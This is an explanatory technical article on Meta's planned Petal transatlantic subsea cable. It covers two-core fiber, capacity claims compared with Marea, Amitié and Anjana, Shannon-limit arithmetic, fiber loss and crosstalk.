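# Petal: Meta's planned petabit subsea cable between the United States and France

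## What Meta announced and how a subsea cable works

Petal is a subsea cable that Meta plans to lay between the United States and France. Subsea cables carry data along the seabed as light through glass fibers about as thick as a human hair. Meta says they carry roughly 99% of the traffic between continents. Live Science's *New 4,300-mile-long internet cable will shuttle data along the ocean floor* traces that figure to the International Telecommunication Union, the United Nations agency for digital technologies.

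Meta announced Petal in a news post on 21 September 2026. *Inside Petal* (Rivera Hartling, Pecci and Mitchell, 2026), published on Meta's engineering blog the same day, explains the technical side. Meta plans for the cable to run about 7,000 km (4,300 miles), enter service in 2029 and carry 1 petabit per second (Pbps), which equals 1,000 terabits per second (Tbps) or 125 terabytes per second. The cable has not been built yet, so these are design figures, and the 2029 date still depends on permits and manufacturing.

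Four companies share the work on Petal. Meta pays for the cable and will operate it, according to TeleSemana's *Meta, NEC y Sumitomo Electric proyectan el cable transatlántico Petal para 2029* (2026), which summarizes a joint statement by Meta and its two Japanese partners. The first partner, the electronics company NEC, is the system supplier, which designs and builds the cable system. NEC (2021) says this work includes ocean surveys, route design, the manufacture and installation of cable and repeaters, training, and testing before delivery. It says it has built more than 300,000 km of cable over more than 50 years. Most of that business has been in Asia. Takahiro Kashima, a director in NEC's submarine business, told the South Korean newspaper 파이낸셜뉴스 that the Atlantic had been a hard market for the company to enter and that its newest technology had won it orders there (*AI 데이터 실어나를 빛의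 고속도로… 메타는 日기업 택했다*, 2026).

Sumitomo Electric, the other Japanese partner, supplies the fiber. The French telecommunications company Orange is working with Meta on plans to bring the cable ashore in France.

The companies did not give a cost. Meta's post does not name the landing points, only the US and "France's Atlantic coast". French coverage, such as Clubic's *Meta dévoile Petal, un surpuissant câble sous-marin*, also gives no price and no location more exact than the Atlantic coast. Landing points usually become public when a cable's owner applies for a licence to land it.

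### From a data center to the far shore

Meta's *Taking the plunge* (2025) describes data centers as the main gathering points of the company's network, and cables connect them to one another. When someone in France opens a photograph stored in a Meta data center in the United States, the photograph leaves the data center as a stream of bits. It travels over ordinary land fiber to a landing station, a building near the shore where the subsea cable connects to the land network.

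Terminal equipment, usually in the landing station, turns the bits into light. A laser produces a steady beam of infrared light, and a modulator varies the beam's strength, phase and polarization so that each change represents several bits. Many lasers work at once, each at a slightly different wavelength, and an optical component combines their beams into one fiber. At the far end, the equipment separates the wavelengths and converts the light back into bits. The equipment needs rack space and electricity, which are scarce near the beach, and Ciena, which makes such equipment, stresses that every rack unit and every watt matters in a subsea landing station.

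Light travels through the fiber's core, the thin central region of the glass. The core has a slightly higher refractive index than the glass around it, so light that meets the boundary at a shallow angle reflects back into the core and follows it, even around gentle bends. Petal's fibers are planned to have two cores each instead of the conventional one, which is the main new feature of the cable's design.

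Optical fiber is drawn from a thick glass rod called a preform. At Sumitomo Electric's plant in Yokohama, 파이낸셜뉴스 reports, the preform hangs vertically on the third floor, heat softens it, and a thread 0.125 mm wide winds onto a reel on the ground floor. A two-core preform is 2 to 3 m long and 20 cm wide, according to Rivera Hartling and colleagues. Drawing it down to 0.125 mm makes it 1,600 times thinner and so about 2.6 million times longer. Petal needs enough fiber for 48 Atlantic crossings, and a 2.5 m preform would yield about 6,400 km if none were wasted, slightly less than one crossing on Petal's route.

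Each fiber ordinarily carries traffic in one direction only, so two-way traffic takes two fibers, and engineers count fibers in pairs. Petal is to have 24 pairs, or 48 fibers. Anjana, Meta's newest Atlantic cable, also has 24 pairs, as will Candle, a cable of about 8,000 km between Japan and Singapore that SoftBank (2025) announced with Meta and other partners. Capacity figures normally refer to one direction, so a pair rated at 20 Tbps can carry 20 Tbps each way at the same time.

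Adding fiber pairs would let a cable carry more data, but the fibers take up only a small space in the middle of the cable, inside layers that protect them from water pressure and strain. Kashima showed the newspaper's reporter a cross-section and said there was almost no room to add fibers. Each of Petal's fibers is planned to have two cores, so its 24 pairs are meant to carry as much data as 48 conventional pairs.

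Even very clear glass absorbs and scatters light. The best subsea fiber loses about half the light after 20 km and more than nine tenths after 70 km, so no usable signal would cross an ocean without amplification. Cables therefore have repeaters, which are sealed housings on the seabed that contain optical amplifiers. A 7,000 km route typically needs around 100 repeaters, or about one every 70 km.

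The amplifiers strengthen the light without first turning it into an electrical signal. In the usual kind, which dates from the 1980s, the signal passes through a few meters of fiber containing erbium. A small pump laser feeds energy into the erbium atoms, and the passing signal makes them release that energy as more light of the same wavelength. Each amplifier also adds a little noise, which builds up through a hundred repeaters. This noise is one of the main limits on how much data a path can carry across an ocean.

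Petal has 48 fibers with two cores each, and every core needs its own amplifier, so each repeater is to hold 96 amplifiers. Tom's Hardware's *Meta's new transoceanic undersea cable boasts a whopping petabit of bandwidth* gives the same number. The whole route would need roughly 9,600 amplifiers.

High-voltage power feeding equipment on shore powers the repeaters by driving a direct current along a metal conductor inside the cable. The current passes through one repeater after another and returns through the sea. Because the repeaters are in series, they share the supply's voltage. Petal's repeaters work with existing 18-kilovolt supplies, according to Mediasat's *Meta to lay a 1 Pbps internet cable across the Atlantic* (2026). If one such supply had to power the entire line, each repeater and its 70 km of conductor would share about 180 volts on average. That is not much for each repeater's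 96 amplifiers, which is why designers of long cables plan power use as carefully as the number of fibers.

Long cables commonly draw power from both ends. According to the joint statement, as reported by TeleSemana, NEC's repeaters are meant to use so little power that one end can supply all of Petal. The cable could then keep running if the power supply at the other end failed.

At the end of the crossing, the cable has to run from the seabed to a building, often under a public beach. Orange landed Amitié, an earlier transatlantic cable, at Le Porge near Bordeaux in 2021, after bad weather ended the first two attempts. Contractors had drilled a horizontal passage 20 m below the beach and dunes, and the land route followed existing paths and road edges to spare the forest, according to Computer Weekly's *Orange announces landing of new transatlantic submarine cable in France*. As Amitié's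 landing provider, Orange operates and maintains the French landing station and supplies the links to Bordeaux, Paris and Lyon, and from there to the rest of Europe. Meta has not said whether Orange will have the same role in Petal. Wherever Petal comes ashore, terminal equipment will turn the light back into bits, and the photograph will travel the rest of the way over land fiber and a home connection.

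### Design capacity and lit capacity

The figure of 1 Pbps is Petal's design capacity, the most it is meant to carry once fully equipped. Lit capacity is the part of the design capacity for which terminal equipment is installed and switched on. It can remain below the design capacity for years. The fibers and repeaters are hardly practical to change once they are in the sea, but the terminal equipment is on land, where an owner can add it rack by rack as traffic grows and delay the expense until then.

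For example, the licence application for Aurora, a cable that Meta plans between the United States and Denmark, describes 24 fiber pairs at 20.7 Tbps each, for a design capacity of about 497 Tbps. SubTel Forum (2026) notes that the application does not specify how much of this would be lit when service begins. Aurora is also planned as an open cable, in which separate fiber owners run their own terminal equipment. Some fiber may be sold dark, with no equipment attached, for the buyer to light. The lit capacity of such a cable depends on the decisions of several companies.

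Meta wrote in its news post that Petal "will deliver" 1 Pbps, but gave no separate figure for how much capacity it will activate in 2029. A cable designed for 1 Pbps can carry a small part of that in its first year without anything being wrong with it.

### How much a petabit per second is

Meta's own comparison is with music: 1 Pbps is roughly the capacity that 75% of the world's population would need to stream music at the same time. The arithmetic is easy to check. The world has about 8.2 billion people, and 75% of them is 6.15 billion. Dividing the cable's capacity among them gives

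1,000,000,000,000,000 bits per second ÷ 6,150,000,000 people ≈ 163,000 bits per second each.

That is about 160 kilobits per second, enough for compressed music of decent quality. Tom's Hardware gives the same rate as the maximum at which the comparison holds. The comparison is fair, but it depends heavily on the audio format. Uncompressed CD audio takes about 1,400 kilobits per second, so Petal could serve about 700 million listeners, or fewer than one person in eleven. For high-definition video at 5 megabits per second, it could serve 200 million viewers.

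It also only illustrates size. Streaming services keep copies of popular songs and films in data centers near their customers, so most of what people play never crosses an ocean.

Press reports often present a cable's capacity as its speed. The headline of TechRadar's *Meta unfurls Petal, a 1,000,000 Gbps internet cable 4,300 miles long* describes Petal as 3.3 million times quicker than the average US connection. The ratio is correct for a home line of about 300 megabits per second, but it compares the total capacity of a shared trunk route with that of a line into one house. Adding lanes to a motorway similarly lets more cars through in an hour without making each car faster.

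Home download speeds will stay about the same with Petal. They depend on the broadband package, the Wi-Fi, the server at the other end and any congestion on the way, as BGR's *Meta's Petal Subsea Cable Is A World First* explains. The Atlantic crossing is seldom the bottleneck. If the existing cables were full, new capacity would relieve the shortage, and users might notice the difference.

Delay is the time a signal takes to travel through the cable. Light travels through glass at about 200,000 km per second, two thirds of its speed in a vacuum, so a signal takes about 35 milliseconds to travel 7,000 km and 70 to go there and back. A second core does not shorten this delay, and a cable with a tenth of Petal's capacity on the same route would deliver the first bit of a message just as soon.

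### Meta's four claims

Meta makes four claims about how Petal ranks against other cables. Its two posts word these claims differently, which affects any comparison, so the table gives both versions.

| Subject | Meta, news post | Rivera Hartling and colleagues, engineering post |
|---|---|---|
| Petabit capacity | "the first subsea cable with petabit capacity to be deployed across an ocean" | "the first transoceanic subsea cable at petabit capacity" |
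| Multi-core fiber | "the first cable system with multi-core fiber technology deployed at transoceanic distances" | "the first to deploy multi-core fiber at scale" |
| Comparison with today's cables | "doubling the capacity of today's most advanced transoceanic cables" | "doubling what today's most advanced subsea cables carry at this distance" |
| Size of the step | "the single largest generational increase in capacity of any transoceanic subsea cable system, ever" | "the single largest generational increase in cable capacity of any repeatered subsea system, ever" |

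The second claim refers to multi-core fiber, which is any fiber with more than one core. Petal's two-core fiber is the simplest kind. The claim comes with two different conditions, one about distance and one about scale, and a cable could meet either without the other. The third claim is a comparison with Anjana, which Rivera Hartling and colleagues put at 0.5 Pbps. The fourth is about the increase in capacity from one generation of cables to the next, here from 0.5 to 1 Pbps. Its two versions also cover different sets of cables. The "repeatered" version excludes cables short enough to work without amplifiers on the seabed, while the "transoceanic" version excludes every cable that does not cross an ocean, even if it has repeaters.

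Other accounts drop some of these conditions. Telecompaper's *Meta, NEC and Sumitomo plan petabit-class trans-Atlantic submarine cable* reports that the three companies call Petal the world's first commercial petabit optical submarine cable system, a description that adds "commercial" but doesn't mention an ocean. Live Science calls it the first commercial subsea system to use multi-core fiber, at any distance or scale. The broadest claim appears above the report by Cooter (2026), *Meta floats project to lay first petabit submarine fiberoptic cable*, and gives Petal twice the capacity of any undersea cable "yet built or planned". Cooter's examples are a 320 Tbps Amazon cable between the United States and Ireland and a 400 Tbps cable between Australia and the United States. Meta itself compares Petal with today's cables and makes no claim about what other companies may have planned by 2029.

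## Marea, Amitié and Anjana: how Meta's Atlantic cables grew

Meta compares Petal with Anjana, which followed Marea and Amitié. Rivera Hartling and colleagues present Marea, Amitié and Anjana as one line of development. They leave out Havfrue, a cable from New Jersey to Ireland, Denmark and Norway in which Meta also has an interest.

| | Marea | Amitié | Anjana |
|---|---|---|---|
| In service | February 2018 | 2023 | by May 2026 |
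| US landing | Virginia Beach, Virginia | Lynn, Massachusetts | Myrtle Beach, South Carolina |
| European landing | Bilbao, Spain | Le Porge, France, and Widemouth Bay, England | Santander, Spain |
| Length | about 6,600 km | 6,783 km | 7,121 km |
| Owners | Microsoft, Meta, Telxius | Aqua Comms, Meta, Microsoft, Vodafone | Meta |
| Fiber pairs | 8 | 16 | 24 |
| Capacity per pair | 20 Tbps planned, 28 Tbps in a later trial | 25 Tbps | about 20 Tbps |
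| Total capacity | 160 Tbps planned, up to 224 Tbps since | 400 Tbps | about 480 Tbps |

The number of fiber pairs tripled, while the capacity of each pair barely changed. Earlier cables had grown by carrying more data on each fiber instead.

### More data through each fiber

TAT-8, the first fiber-optic cable across the Atlantic, carried 280 megabits per second when it opened in 1988. Its repeaters turned the light into an electrical signal, cleaned it up and sent it on with another laser, so the electronics on the seabed permanently fixed the data rate. Erbium amplifiers reached the Atlantic in 1996 with the TAT-12/13 cable system. They strengthen every wavelength in the fiber at once, whatever data it carries, which made it practical to use many wavelengths in one fiber. TGN Atlantic, a system of two cables that opened in 2001, had room for 64 wavelengths of 10 gigabits per second on each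 fiber pair. Each cable had four fiber pairs and could carry 2.56 terabits per second.

Receivers of that period measured only the brightness of the light. Around 2010 the industry moved to coherent transmission, in which the receiver mixes the incoming light with light from its own laser. The interference reveals the signal's phase as well as its strength, separately for each of the two polarizations, so each pulse can carry more bits. A processor also corrects for dispersion, the smearing of pulses that happens because different wavelengths travel through glass at slightly different speeds. Designers could therefore leave out the stretches of special fiber they had previously used to cancel dispersion.

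According to Curtis in *Subsea Fiber*, the capacity of cables designed for coherent transmission has grown tenfold since 2010. Older cables also gained capacity, because their owners could replace the equipment on shore without replacing the cable on the seabed.

### Marea's several capacities

Marea was the high point of this approach. Meta, then called Facebook, announced the cable in 2016 in *Microsoft and Facebook to build an innovative new subsea cable*, with eight fiber pairs and an "initial estimated design capacity" of 160 Tbps. Telxius, the infrastructure company of Spain's Telefónica, runs it. Microsoft and Meta each own two pairs and Telxius owns three, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Infinera reaches record 30Tbps speeds MAREA trans-Atlantic submarine cable*, and Amazon's cloud division acquired the eighth from Telxius in 2019.

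Engineers designed Marea to carry as much data as possible on each fiber pair. Steve Grubb, an optical network architect at Facebook, explained how in an interview with Bennett (2021), in *ICE6 Trial on MAREA Trans-Atlantic Cable Yields Two Record Results*. The fiber has a core of pure silica, which loses little light, and a large cross-section, which spreads the light out and so reduces the distortion that intense light causes in glass. The repeaters are only 56 km apart, which limits noise by keeping the signal from getting very faint. If the fiber loses half its light every 20 km, the signal falls to about a seventh of its strength before the next repeater amplifies it.

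Marea is also an open cable. Microsoft wrote that it works with a variety of networking equipment, which lets the owners buy new terminals from whichever maker has the best ones. That is why published figures for the cable differ so much:

- 160 Tbps is the estimate from 2016, at 20 Tbps per pair.
- 192 Tbps is eight times 24 Tbps, the rate per pair that Grubb gave for the terminal equipment before the 2021 upgrade trial.
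- 200 Tbps is the total that Data Center Dynamics reports for 2018, with terminals from the equipment maker Infinera.
- 224 Tbps is Grubb's figure after Infinera tried its next generation of terminals on the cable and reached 28 Tbps on one pair.

Infinera also reported 30 Tbps on a fiber pair in that trial, but Bennett, who worked for Infinera, calls this a "hero result". That rate leaves no margin for aging parts or repairs, and an operator would not sell capacity based on it.

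In Meta's engineering post, Rivera Hartling and colleagues write that Petal will have 5.5 times Marea's capacity. This implies about 182 Tbps for Marea, or 22.7 per pair, which matches none of the published totals. Petal would have 6.25 times Marea's original 160 Tbps, but only 4.5 times the later figure of 224 Tbps. Meta does not explain its choice, though 182 Tbps is a reasonable middle value for a cable whose owners each install their own terminals. Petal's capacity is uncertain for the same reason, since a design capacity assumes a certain generation of terminals, and Marea's rose by 40% without any work at sea.

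### The Shannon limit

Gains of that size are getting harder to achieve. Offshore Energy's *Infinera Ups Spectral Efficiency Over MAREA Cable System* reports that one fiber pair carried 6.21 bits per second for each hertz of bandwidth in Infinera's 2018 trial. Seven years later, Telxius and Ciena reached 7.0, an increase of 13%. Converge Digest's *Telxius and Ciena set 1.3 Tbps record on transatlantic Marea cable* calls this the highest value yet for a transatlantic link. The later trial also reached 1.3 Tbps on a single wavelength, about twice the best of 2021, but a faster wavelength takes up more of the spectrum, so fewer fit into the fiber. The main benefit is that the owner needs fewer lasers and less rack space for the same traffic.

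The obstacle is a theorem that the American mathematician Claude Shannon published in 1948. It gives the highest rate at which a noisy channel can carry data without errors:

capacity = bandwidth × log2(1 + signal-to-noise ratio)

Bandwidth is the range of frequencies the signal occupies, in hertz. The signal-to-noise ratio is signal power divided by noise power. The formula applies to each polarization separately, so a fiber that uses both has twice the capacity. No coding scheme or processor can exceed the limit, and current terminals come fairly close to it.

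Capacity grows in proportion to bandwidth but only logarithmically with the signal-to-noise ratio, so each doubling of the ratio adds at most one bit per second per hertz. Suppose a path has a ratio of 10, which is about the least that Marea's record of 7.0 bits per second per hertz requires in each polarization. The table shows what an engineer could do with that path and its power.

| Option | Paths | Ratio on each path | Total, bits per second per hertz | Gain |
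|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 1 | 10 | 3.46 | |
| Double the power on the same path | 1 | 20 | 4.39 | 27% |
| Spend the added power on a second, identical path | 2 | 10 | 6.92 | 100% |
| Split the original power over two paths | 2 | 5 | 5.17 | 49% |
| Split the original power over four paths | 4 | 2.5 | 7.23 | 109% |

A second path makes better use of extra power than the first does, and it raises the total by half even without extra power.

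The 2018 trial on Marea allows a check against a real cable. Infinera also sent the signal across the ocean and back, 13,210 km in all, and got 4.46 bits per second per hertz. Twice the distance means twice as many amplifiers and about twice the noise, so the signal-to-noise ratio should halve. The results are consistent with that, since the formula gives a minimum ratio in each polarization of 7.6 for 6.21 bits per second per hertz and 3.7 for 4.46. Halving the ratio reduced capacity by only 28%. Two paths with the lower ratio would together have carried 44% more than one path with the higher ratio, close to the 49% in the table.

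The example assumes that every path has the same amount of noise, which is roughly true if the fibers and amplifiers are identical. It also assumes that high power causes no distortion. In real glass, intense light slightly changes the refractive index, and the wavelengths begin to disturb one another. Beyond a certain power the signal gets worse, so doubling the power on a busy fiber would give a gain of less than 27%, and possibly none. This distortion strengthens the case for a second path.

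The table also leaves out the price of the extra fiber, amplifiers and terminals.

### Spreading the power over more fibers

The alternative is spatial division multiplexing (SDM), which adds parallel light paths and runs each at modest power. APNIC's *Spatial Division Multiplexing* (2023) describes SDM as more a philosophy than a technology, and dates its use in new cable designs from 2020.

SDM suits subsea cables because they receive all their power from their ends. According to *Importance of Amplifier Physics in Maximizing the Capacity of Submarine Links* (2018), this becomes a basic limit at about 5,000 km, and every cable in Meta's Atlantic line is longer than that. The paper concludes that such cables should have tens of paths in each direction, with less data in each. It also finds that dividing power optimally among the wavelengths, rather than evenly as in earlier SDM studies,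 would raise the theoretical capacity per fiber by 70%.

The whole cable has a formula of its own, which *Supply-Power-Constrained Cable Capacity Maximization Using Multi-Layer Neural Networks* (2020) gives as

C = 2MB log2(1 + SNR)

where M is the number of paths, B the bandwidth of each, SNR the signal-to-noise ratio, and the 2 stands for the two polarizations. Under a fixed power supply, a larger M means a smaller SNR. M sits outside the logarithm, so the trade pays off for a long time, but not forever. Without other losses, the path in the example could never exceed 14.4 bits per second per hertz, however finely the engineer divided its power. In practice, accumulated noise also takes up part of each amplifier's output, and this share grows as the signal gets weaker. Cost usually sets the limit first, at about 25 to 50 fiber pairs by the paper's estimate. Petal's two-core fibers are to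 give it the equivalent of 48 pairs, near the top of that range.

Google's Dunant was the first long-distance cable to follow this plan. It has connected Virginia Beach with the French Atlantic coast since 2021 and has 12 fiber pairs and a capacity of 250 Tbps. Curtis explains that its repeaters save power by sharing pump lasers. Older designs gave each fiber pair two pumps of its own, so 12 pairs would need 24. Dunant divides the light from eight pumps among all its pairs. If one pump fails, every pair loses a little power but keeps working.

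In 2022, the optical communications conference OFC announced that a later field trial on Dunant had reached 307.2 Tbps. Each fiber pair carried 25.6 Tbps, 9% less than the 28 Tbps on Marea, but the whole cable carried 37% more than Marea's 224 Tbps. Jeremie Renaudier of Nokia Bell Labs told Curtis that such a system is "sub-optimal on a per-fiber basis". The owner accepts this because the whole cable carries more.

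### Amitié and Anjana

Amitié has 16 fiber pairs, twice as many as Marea. Alcatel Submarine Networks built it, and its owners took it over on 16 July 2023, according to Data Center Dynamics' *Aqua Comms, Meta, Microsoft, and Vodafone complete trans-Atlantic Amitié cable*. Aqua Comms, one of its four owners, announced it as the highest-capacity transoceanic cable yet deployed, at 400 Tbps. Some listings still give 320 Tbps, or 20 Tbps per pair, which is the rate first estimated for Marea. The 400 Tbps figure works out to 25 Tbps per pair, within the range Marea's owners had already reached, so most of the growth came from the additional pairs.

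Amitié also gave the owners a more northerly route than Marea, which runs well to the south of the older cables around New York. Amitié was the first cable to link Boston directly to Europe and Bordeaux directly to North America.

Anjana differs from Meta's earlier Atlantic cables in ownership as well as fiber count. Meta's *Anjana, el mayor cable transatlántico submarino del mundo, aterriza en Santander* (2024) describes it as the first transatlantic cable that the company owns entirely. Meta owns two fiber pairs on Marea, which came to 40 Tbps at the planned rate, and 24 pairs on Anjana, with a capacity of about 480 Tbps. The capacity Meta owns therefore grew twelvefold between the two cables, far more than their total capacity did.

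Meta gives Anjana's total capacity as "almost 500" Tbps, rounded to 0.5 Pbps in the engineering post. NEC announced half a petabit when it won the contract to build it, and Hardy, in *NEC to build a transatlantic submarine cable network for Facebook*, inferred from the 24 fiber pairs that the cable would use SDM. *SubOptic 2025 Conference*, a blog report on an industry talk, gives a more exact figure of 480 Tbps. If Petal has exactly double that capacity, it will carry 960 Tbps, 4% short of a full petabit.

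According to the talk, Anjana has 89 repeaters spaced 80 km apart, while Marea's spacing implies about 118 on a shorter route. Over 80 km the signal drops to a sixteenth of its strength, so each amplifier has to boost it more and adds more noise. With the same signal power and equally good fiber and amplifiers, almost twice as much noise would build up over Anjana's route as over Marea's. A designer who wanted the most capacity from each fiber would avoid such wide spacing, but it is a sensible trade-off on a cable with 24 pairs, because there are fewer repeaters to buy and power, and each fiber's capacity falls only logarithmically as noise rises. The speaker put the supply at 8,000 volts, a figure the blog's author asked engineers among the readers to check.

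Anjana entered service only recently. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which licenses cable landings in the United States, allowed it to start service under a temporary authority in December 2025, according to its *Actions Taken Under Submarine Cable Landing License Act* (2025).

The number of fiber pairs cannot keep rising at this pace. The fibers must fit in a standard-size cable, 17 or 24 mm across, because a thicker one needs more material and is heavier to load and lay. Curtis reported in 2023 that researchers expected the limit to be around 32 pairs, or possibly 48, which is twice Anjana's 24.

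### Is Petal the largest step ever?

Meta's *Announcing Petal, a First-of-its-Kind Transoceanic Subsea Cable* (2026) claims the largest "generational increase" ever but does not define the term, which could mean the amount of added capacity or the ratio of new capacity to old.

Measured by the capacity added, the claim holds for Meta's own cables. Capacity rose by about 220 Tbps from Marea to Amitié, assuming the 182 Tbps for Marea that Meta's comparison implies, and by 80 to 100 Tbps from Amitié to Anjana. Petal is designed to add about 500 Tbps. However, any cable that doubles the previous record would pass this test, because it adds as much capacity as the whole previous record, and no earlier increase can have been larger than that. The wider claim about all cables also requires that Anjana, or a cable of about the same size, still holds the record when Petal enters service in 2029.

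The claim does not hold if the increase is measured as a ratio. Amitié had 2.2 times Marea's capacity on the same figures, and Petal is to have twice Anjana's. Older steps were much larger. TAT-12/13 started with 10 gigabits per second in 1996, and five years later each TGN Atlantic cable had a design capacity of 2.56 terabits per second, about 250 times as much. Rivera Hartling and colleagues themselves describe increases in fiber capacity of "10x and more" in the 2010s. A doubling looks modest beside those increases, although they built up over a decade and apply to single fibers, not to a step from one cable to the next.

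In its 2024 announcement of Anjana, Meta rated each of the cable's fiber pairs at 200 times the capacity of transatlantic cables from the 2000s. That implies 100 gigabits per second for the older ones, which is low for a design capacity. A pair on TGN Atlantic could carry 640 gigabits per second, so Anjana's pairs have about 31 times as much capacity. Petal is designed to add more capacity, in terabits per second, than any cable now in service did.

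## Petal's design: two cores in each fiber

Petal gets its added capacity from more paths, each about as fast as one of Anjana's. Petal's 48 two-core fibers are to contain 96 cores, enough for 48 two-way paths. To reach 1 Pbps, each path has to carry

1,000 Tbps ÷ 48 ≈ 20.8 Tbps

each way. Anjana's 480 Tbps comes to 20 Tbps on each of its 24 paths. The half petabit that NEC (2021) announced for the same cable comes to 20.8, exactly Petal's rate.

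That rate is modest for a 7,000 km route. In a trial, Marea reached 28 Tbps on one fiber pair over a slightly shorter distance. Ciena and Meta got 18 Tbps from a fiber pair over 16,608 km when they tested new terminals on Bifrost, a transpacific cable, according to RCR Wireless' *Ciena and Meta claim record subsea transmission speed*. Petal's difficulty is getting 20.8 Tbps from each of two cores in the same fiber.

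According to Live Science, the two cores in each Petal fiber are meant to carry light in opposite directions, so one fiber can replace an ordinary fiber pair. Meta nevertheless counts 24 pairs of fibers, so the word "pair" can be misleading. Tom's Hardware describes 48 fiber pairs with two-core fiber, which a reader could take to mean 96 paths and nearly 2 Pbps.

### Which wavelengths Petal will use

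Sources disagree about which wavelengths Petal will use. Most subsea cables use only the C-band, a range of infrared wavelengths that erbium amplifiers boost well. Mediasat reports that Petal will also use the neighboring L-band. But Rivera Hartling and colleagues list three alternative ways to double Anjana's capacity, including adding the L-band and using two-core fiber, and write that Meta chose two-core fiber.

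Petal will probably use only the C-band. That band is about 4.4 terahertz wide, so carrying 20.8 Tbps in it would take about 4.7 bits per second per hertz, well below the 6.21 achieved on Marea in 2018. If Petal filled both bands at 4.7 bits per second per hertz, it would carry about 2 Pbps. Cables that use both bands also normally have a separate amplifier for each, so 96 cores would need 192 amplifiers in every repeater, but Petal's repeaters are planned to have 96.

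NEC's record also makes a two-band system unlikely. According to *The Japanese Break The One Petabit Barrier Per Fibre Pair* (2025), a post on an industry blog, the American supplier SubCom is the only company to have built and deployed one under the sea. The Internet Society (2025), reporting on that year's SubOptic industry conference, likewise associates SubCom with the L-band and NEC with multi-core fiber.

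Mediasat may have reported what the fiber can carry, which is more than the repeaters will amplify. *126-Tb/s 2-Core Fibre Transmission over 114.6 km × 5 Spans* (Komatsu, Beppu and colleagues, 2024) reports sending 126 Tbps over 573 km by filling both bands of a two-core fiber. Petal will most likely use only the C-band, and the calculations below assume this.

### Two cores in 125 micrometers

A two-core fiber begins as a preform that already contains both cores. Heat and tension stretch the glass but preserve the proportions of its cross-section, so any error in a core's position shrinks by the same factor as the diameter. At Petal's 1,600-fold reduction, a 1 mm error becomes about 0.6 micrometers.

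Sumitomo Electric has sold a two-core fiber for subsea cables since 2023. Petal may not use this exact fiber, but the company's data sheet, *2C Z-PLUS Fiber ULL* (2023), gives figures for the type. The cores can be at most 0.8 micrometers out of place relative to the cladding, the glass around them. On a preform as wide as Petal's, that is equivalent to 1.3 mm.

The fiber has the same outer diameter as an ordinary one, 125 micrometers for the glass and about 250 with the protective coating, which makes it useful in a cable with no room for more fibers. The diameter also limits where the cores can go, because cores too close together exchange light and cores too near the edge lose light into the coating. In Sumitomo Electric's fiber, the light in each core covers an area of 112 square micrometers, equal to a circle about 12 micrometers across.

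A technician joining two lengths of this fiber has to connect each core to its counterpart. In Petal, a mix-up would join an eastbound core to a westbound one. *Latest Trends and Future Prospects of SDM Optical Fiber Research* (Hasegawa, 2024) describes how Sumitomo Electric, Hasegawa's employer, dealt with this problem. The layout is mirror-symmetric, so the fiber looks the same from either end and a technician can install it either way round. The cores are also slightly off center, which distinguishes one from the other without a separate marker in the glass.

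### How much light the fiber loses

Engineers measure loss in decibels (dB). A loss of 3 dB leaves about half the light, and a loss of 10 dB leaves a tenth. Decibels add up along the route. Sumitomo Electric's two-core fiber typically loses 0.158 dB per kilometer, or 11.1 dB over the 70 km between two repeaters.

Most of this loss comes from scattering. As molten glass cools, small variations in its density freeze in place, and each one deflects a little light. Ordinary fiber scatters more light because manufacturers add germanium to the core to raise its refractive index. They can avoid this by making the core from pure silica and lowering the index of the surrounding glass instead, usually with fluorine, so that the core still guides the light. Sumitomo Electric has made such fiber since the 1980s. *World's First 0.14 dB/km Ultra-low Loss Optical Fiber*, by Hasegawa, Tamura and colleagues,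 reports that also reducing the density variations brought the loss of a single-core fiber down to 0.14 dB per kilometer. According to Tom's Hardware, Petal's preforms use ultra-pure synthetic silica to reduce loss.

Two-core fiber still loses slightly more light than the best single-core fiber. The table compares typical losses from the two-core data sheet, Sumitomo Electric's brochure on single-core fiber (*Ultra Low Loss Submarine Optical Fiber*) and *Uncoupled 4-core Fibre with Ultra-low Loss and Low Inter Core Crosstalk*, in which Takahashi, Maeda and colleagues reported a record low loss for fibers with several independent cores.

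| Fiber | Cores | Loss per km | Loss over 70 km | Light left after 70 km |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sumitomo Electric, Z-PLUS Fiber 150 ULL | 1 | 0.144 dB | 10.1 dB | 9.8% |
| Sumitomo Electric, Z-PLUS Fiber ULL | 1 | 0.148 dB | 10.4 dB | 9.2% |
| Takahashi and colleagues | 4 | 0.155 dB | 10.9 dB | 8.2% |
| Sumitomo Electric, 2C Z-PLUS Fiber ULL | 2 | 0.158 dB | 11.1 dB | 7.8% |

The fairest comparison is with the single-core Z-PLUS Fiber ULL, which spreads its light over the same area. The two-core version loses 0.01 dB more per kilometer, or 0.7 dB more over 70 km. Each amplifier then has to amplify the light about 17% more, which adds about 17% more noise. By Shannon's formula, a path with a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 would lose about 6% of its capacity.

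The gap may be smaller by the time Sumitomo Electric makes Petal's fiber. Hasegawa writes that two-core fiber has already matched the optical performance of conventional submarine fiber, and cites a 2023 conference paper on a version with a loss of 0.15 dB per kilometer. At that level, the reduction in capacity would be little more than 1%.

A buyer also has to allow for variation between fibers. Sumitomo Electric guarantees a loss of at most 0.166 dB per kilometer for any one fiber, and an average of at most 0.162 for batches of 4,000 km or more. Petal needs about 336,000 km of fiber. Light crossing the Atlantic passes through many separate lengths of fiber, so the average matters more than the worst case.

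### Crosstalk between the cores

The outer edge of the light in a core extends a little way into the cladding, fading quickly with distance. If another core is close enough, some of the light crosses into it. This stray light is called crosstalk, and it acts as noise on the signal in the second core.

A larger difference in refractive index between core and cladding holds the light more tightly. A trench, which is a ring of glass around the core with an even lower index than the cladding, can strengthen this effect. The patent document *Uncoupled Multicore Optical Fiber* describes a fiber of this kind, meant for cores that carry light in opposite directions. But if tighter confinement squeezes the light into a smaller area, the light becomes more intense and distorts more.

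Crosstalk builds up along the route. The repeaters don't remove it, because they amplify the stray light along with the signal. If every stretch between repeaters adds the same share of stray light, a hundred stretches add a hundred times as much as one.

In Petal, one core is to carry light west and the other east, which reduces crosstalk, the interference from light that leaks between cores. If both cores carried light west, light that leaked from one into the other would reach the American receiver along with the signal. With opposite directions, westbound light that leaks into the eastbound core keeps traveling west, away from that core's receiver in France, and one-way optical components in the repeaters can block it. It could interfere with the eastbound signal only if it also scattered backward, which happens to only a small part of the light. *Capacity Expansion in Submarine Cable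 Systems With Bidirectional Transmission* (Tateno, Takeshita and colleagues, 2023) shows that this arrangement reduces crosstalk enough to change which fiber design is best.

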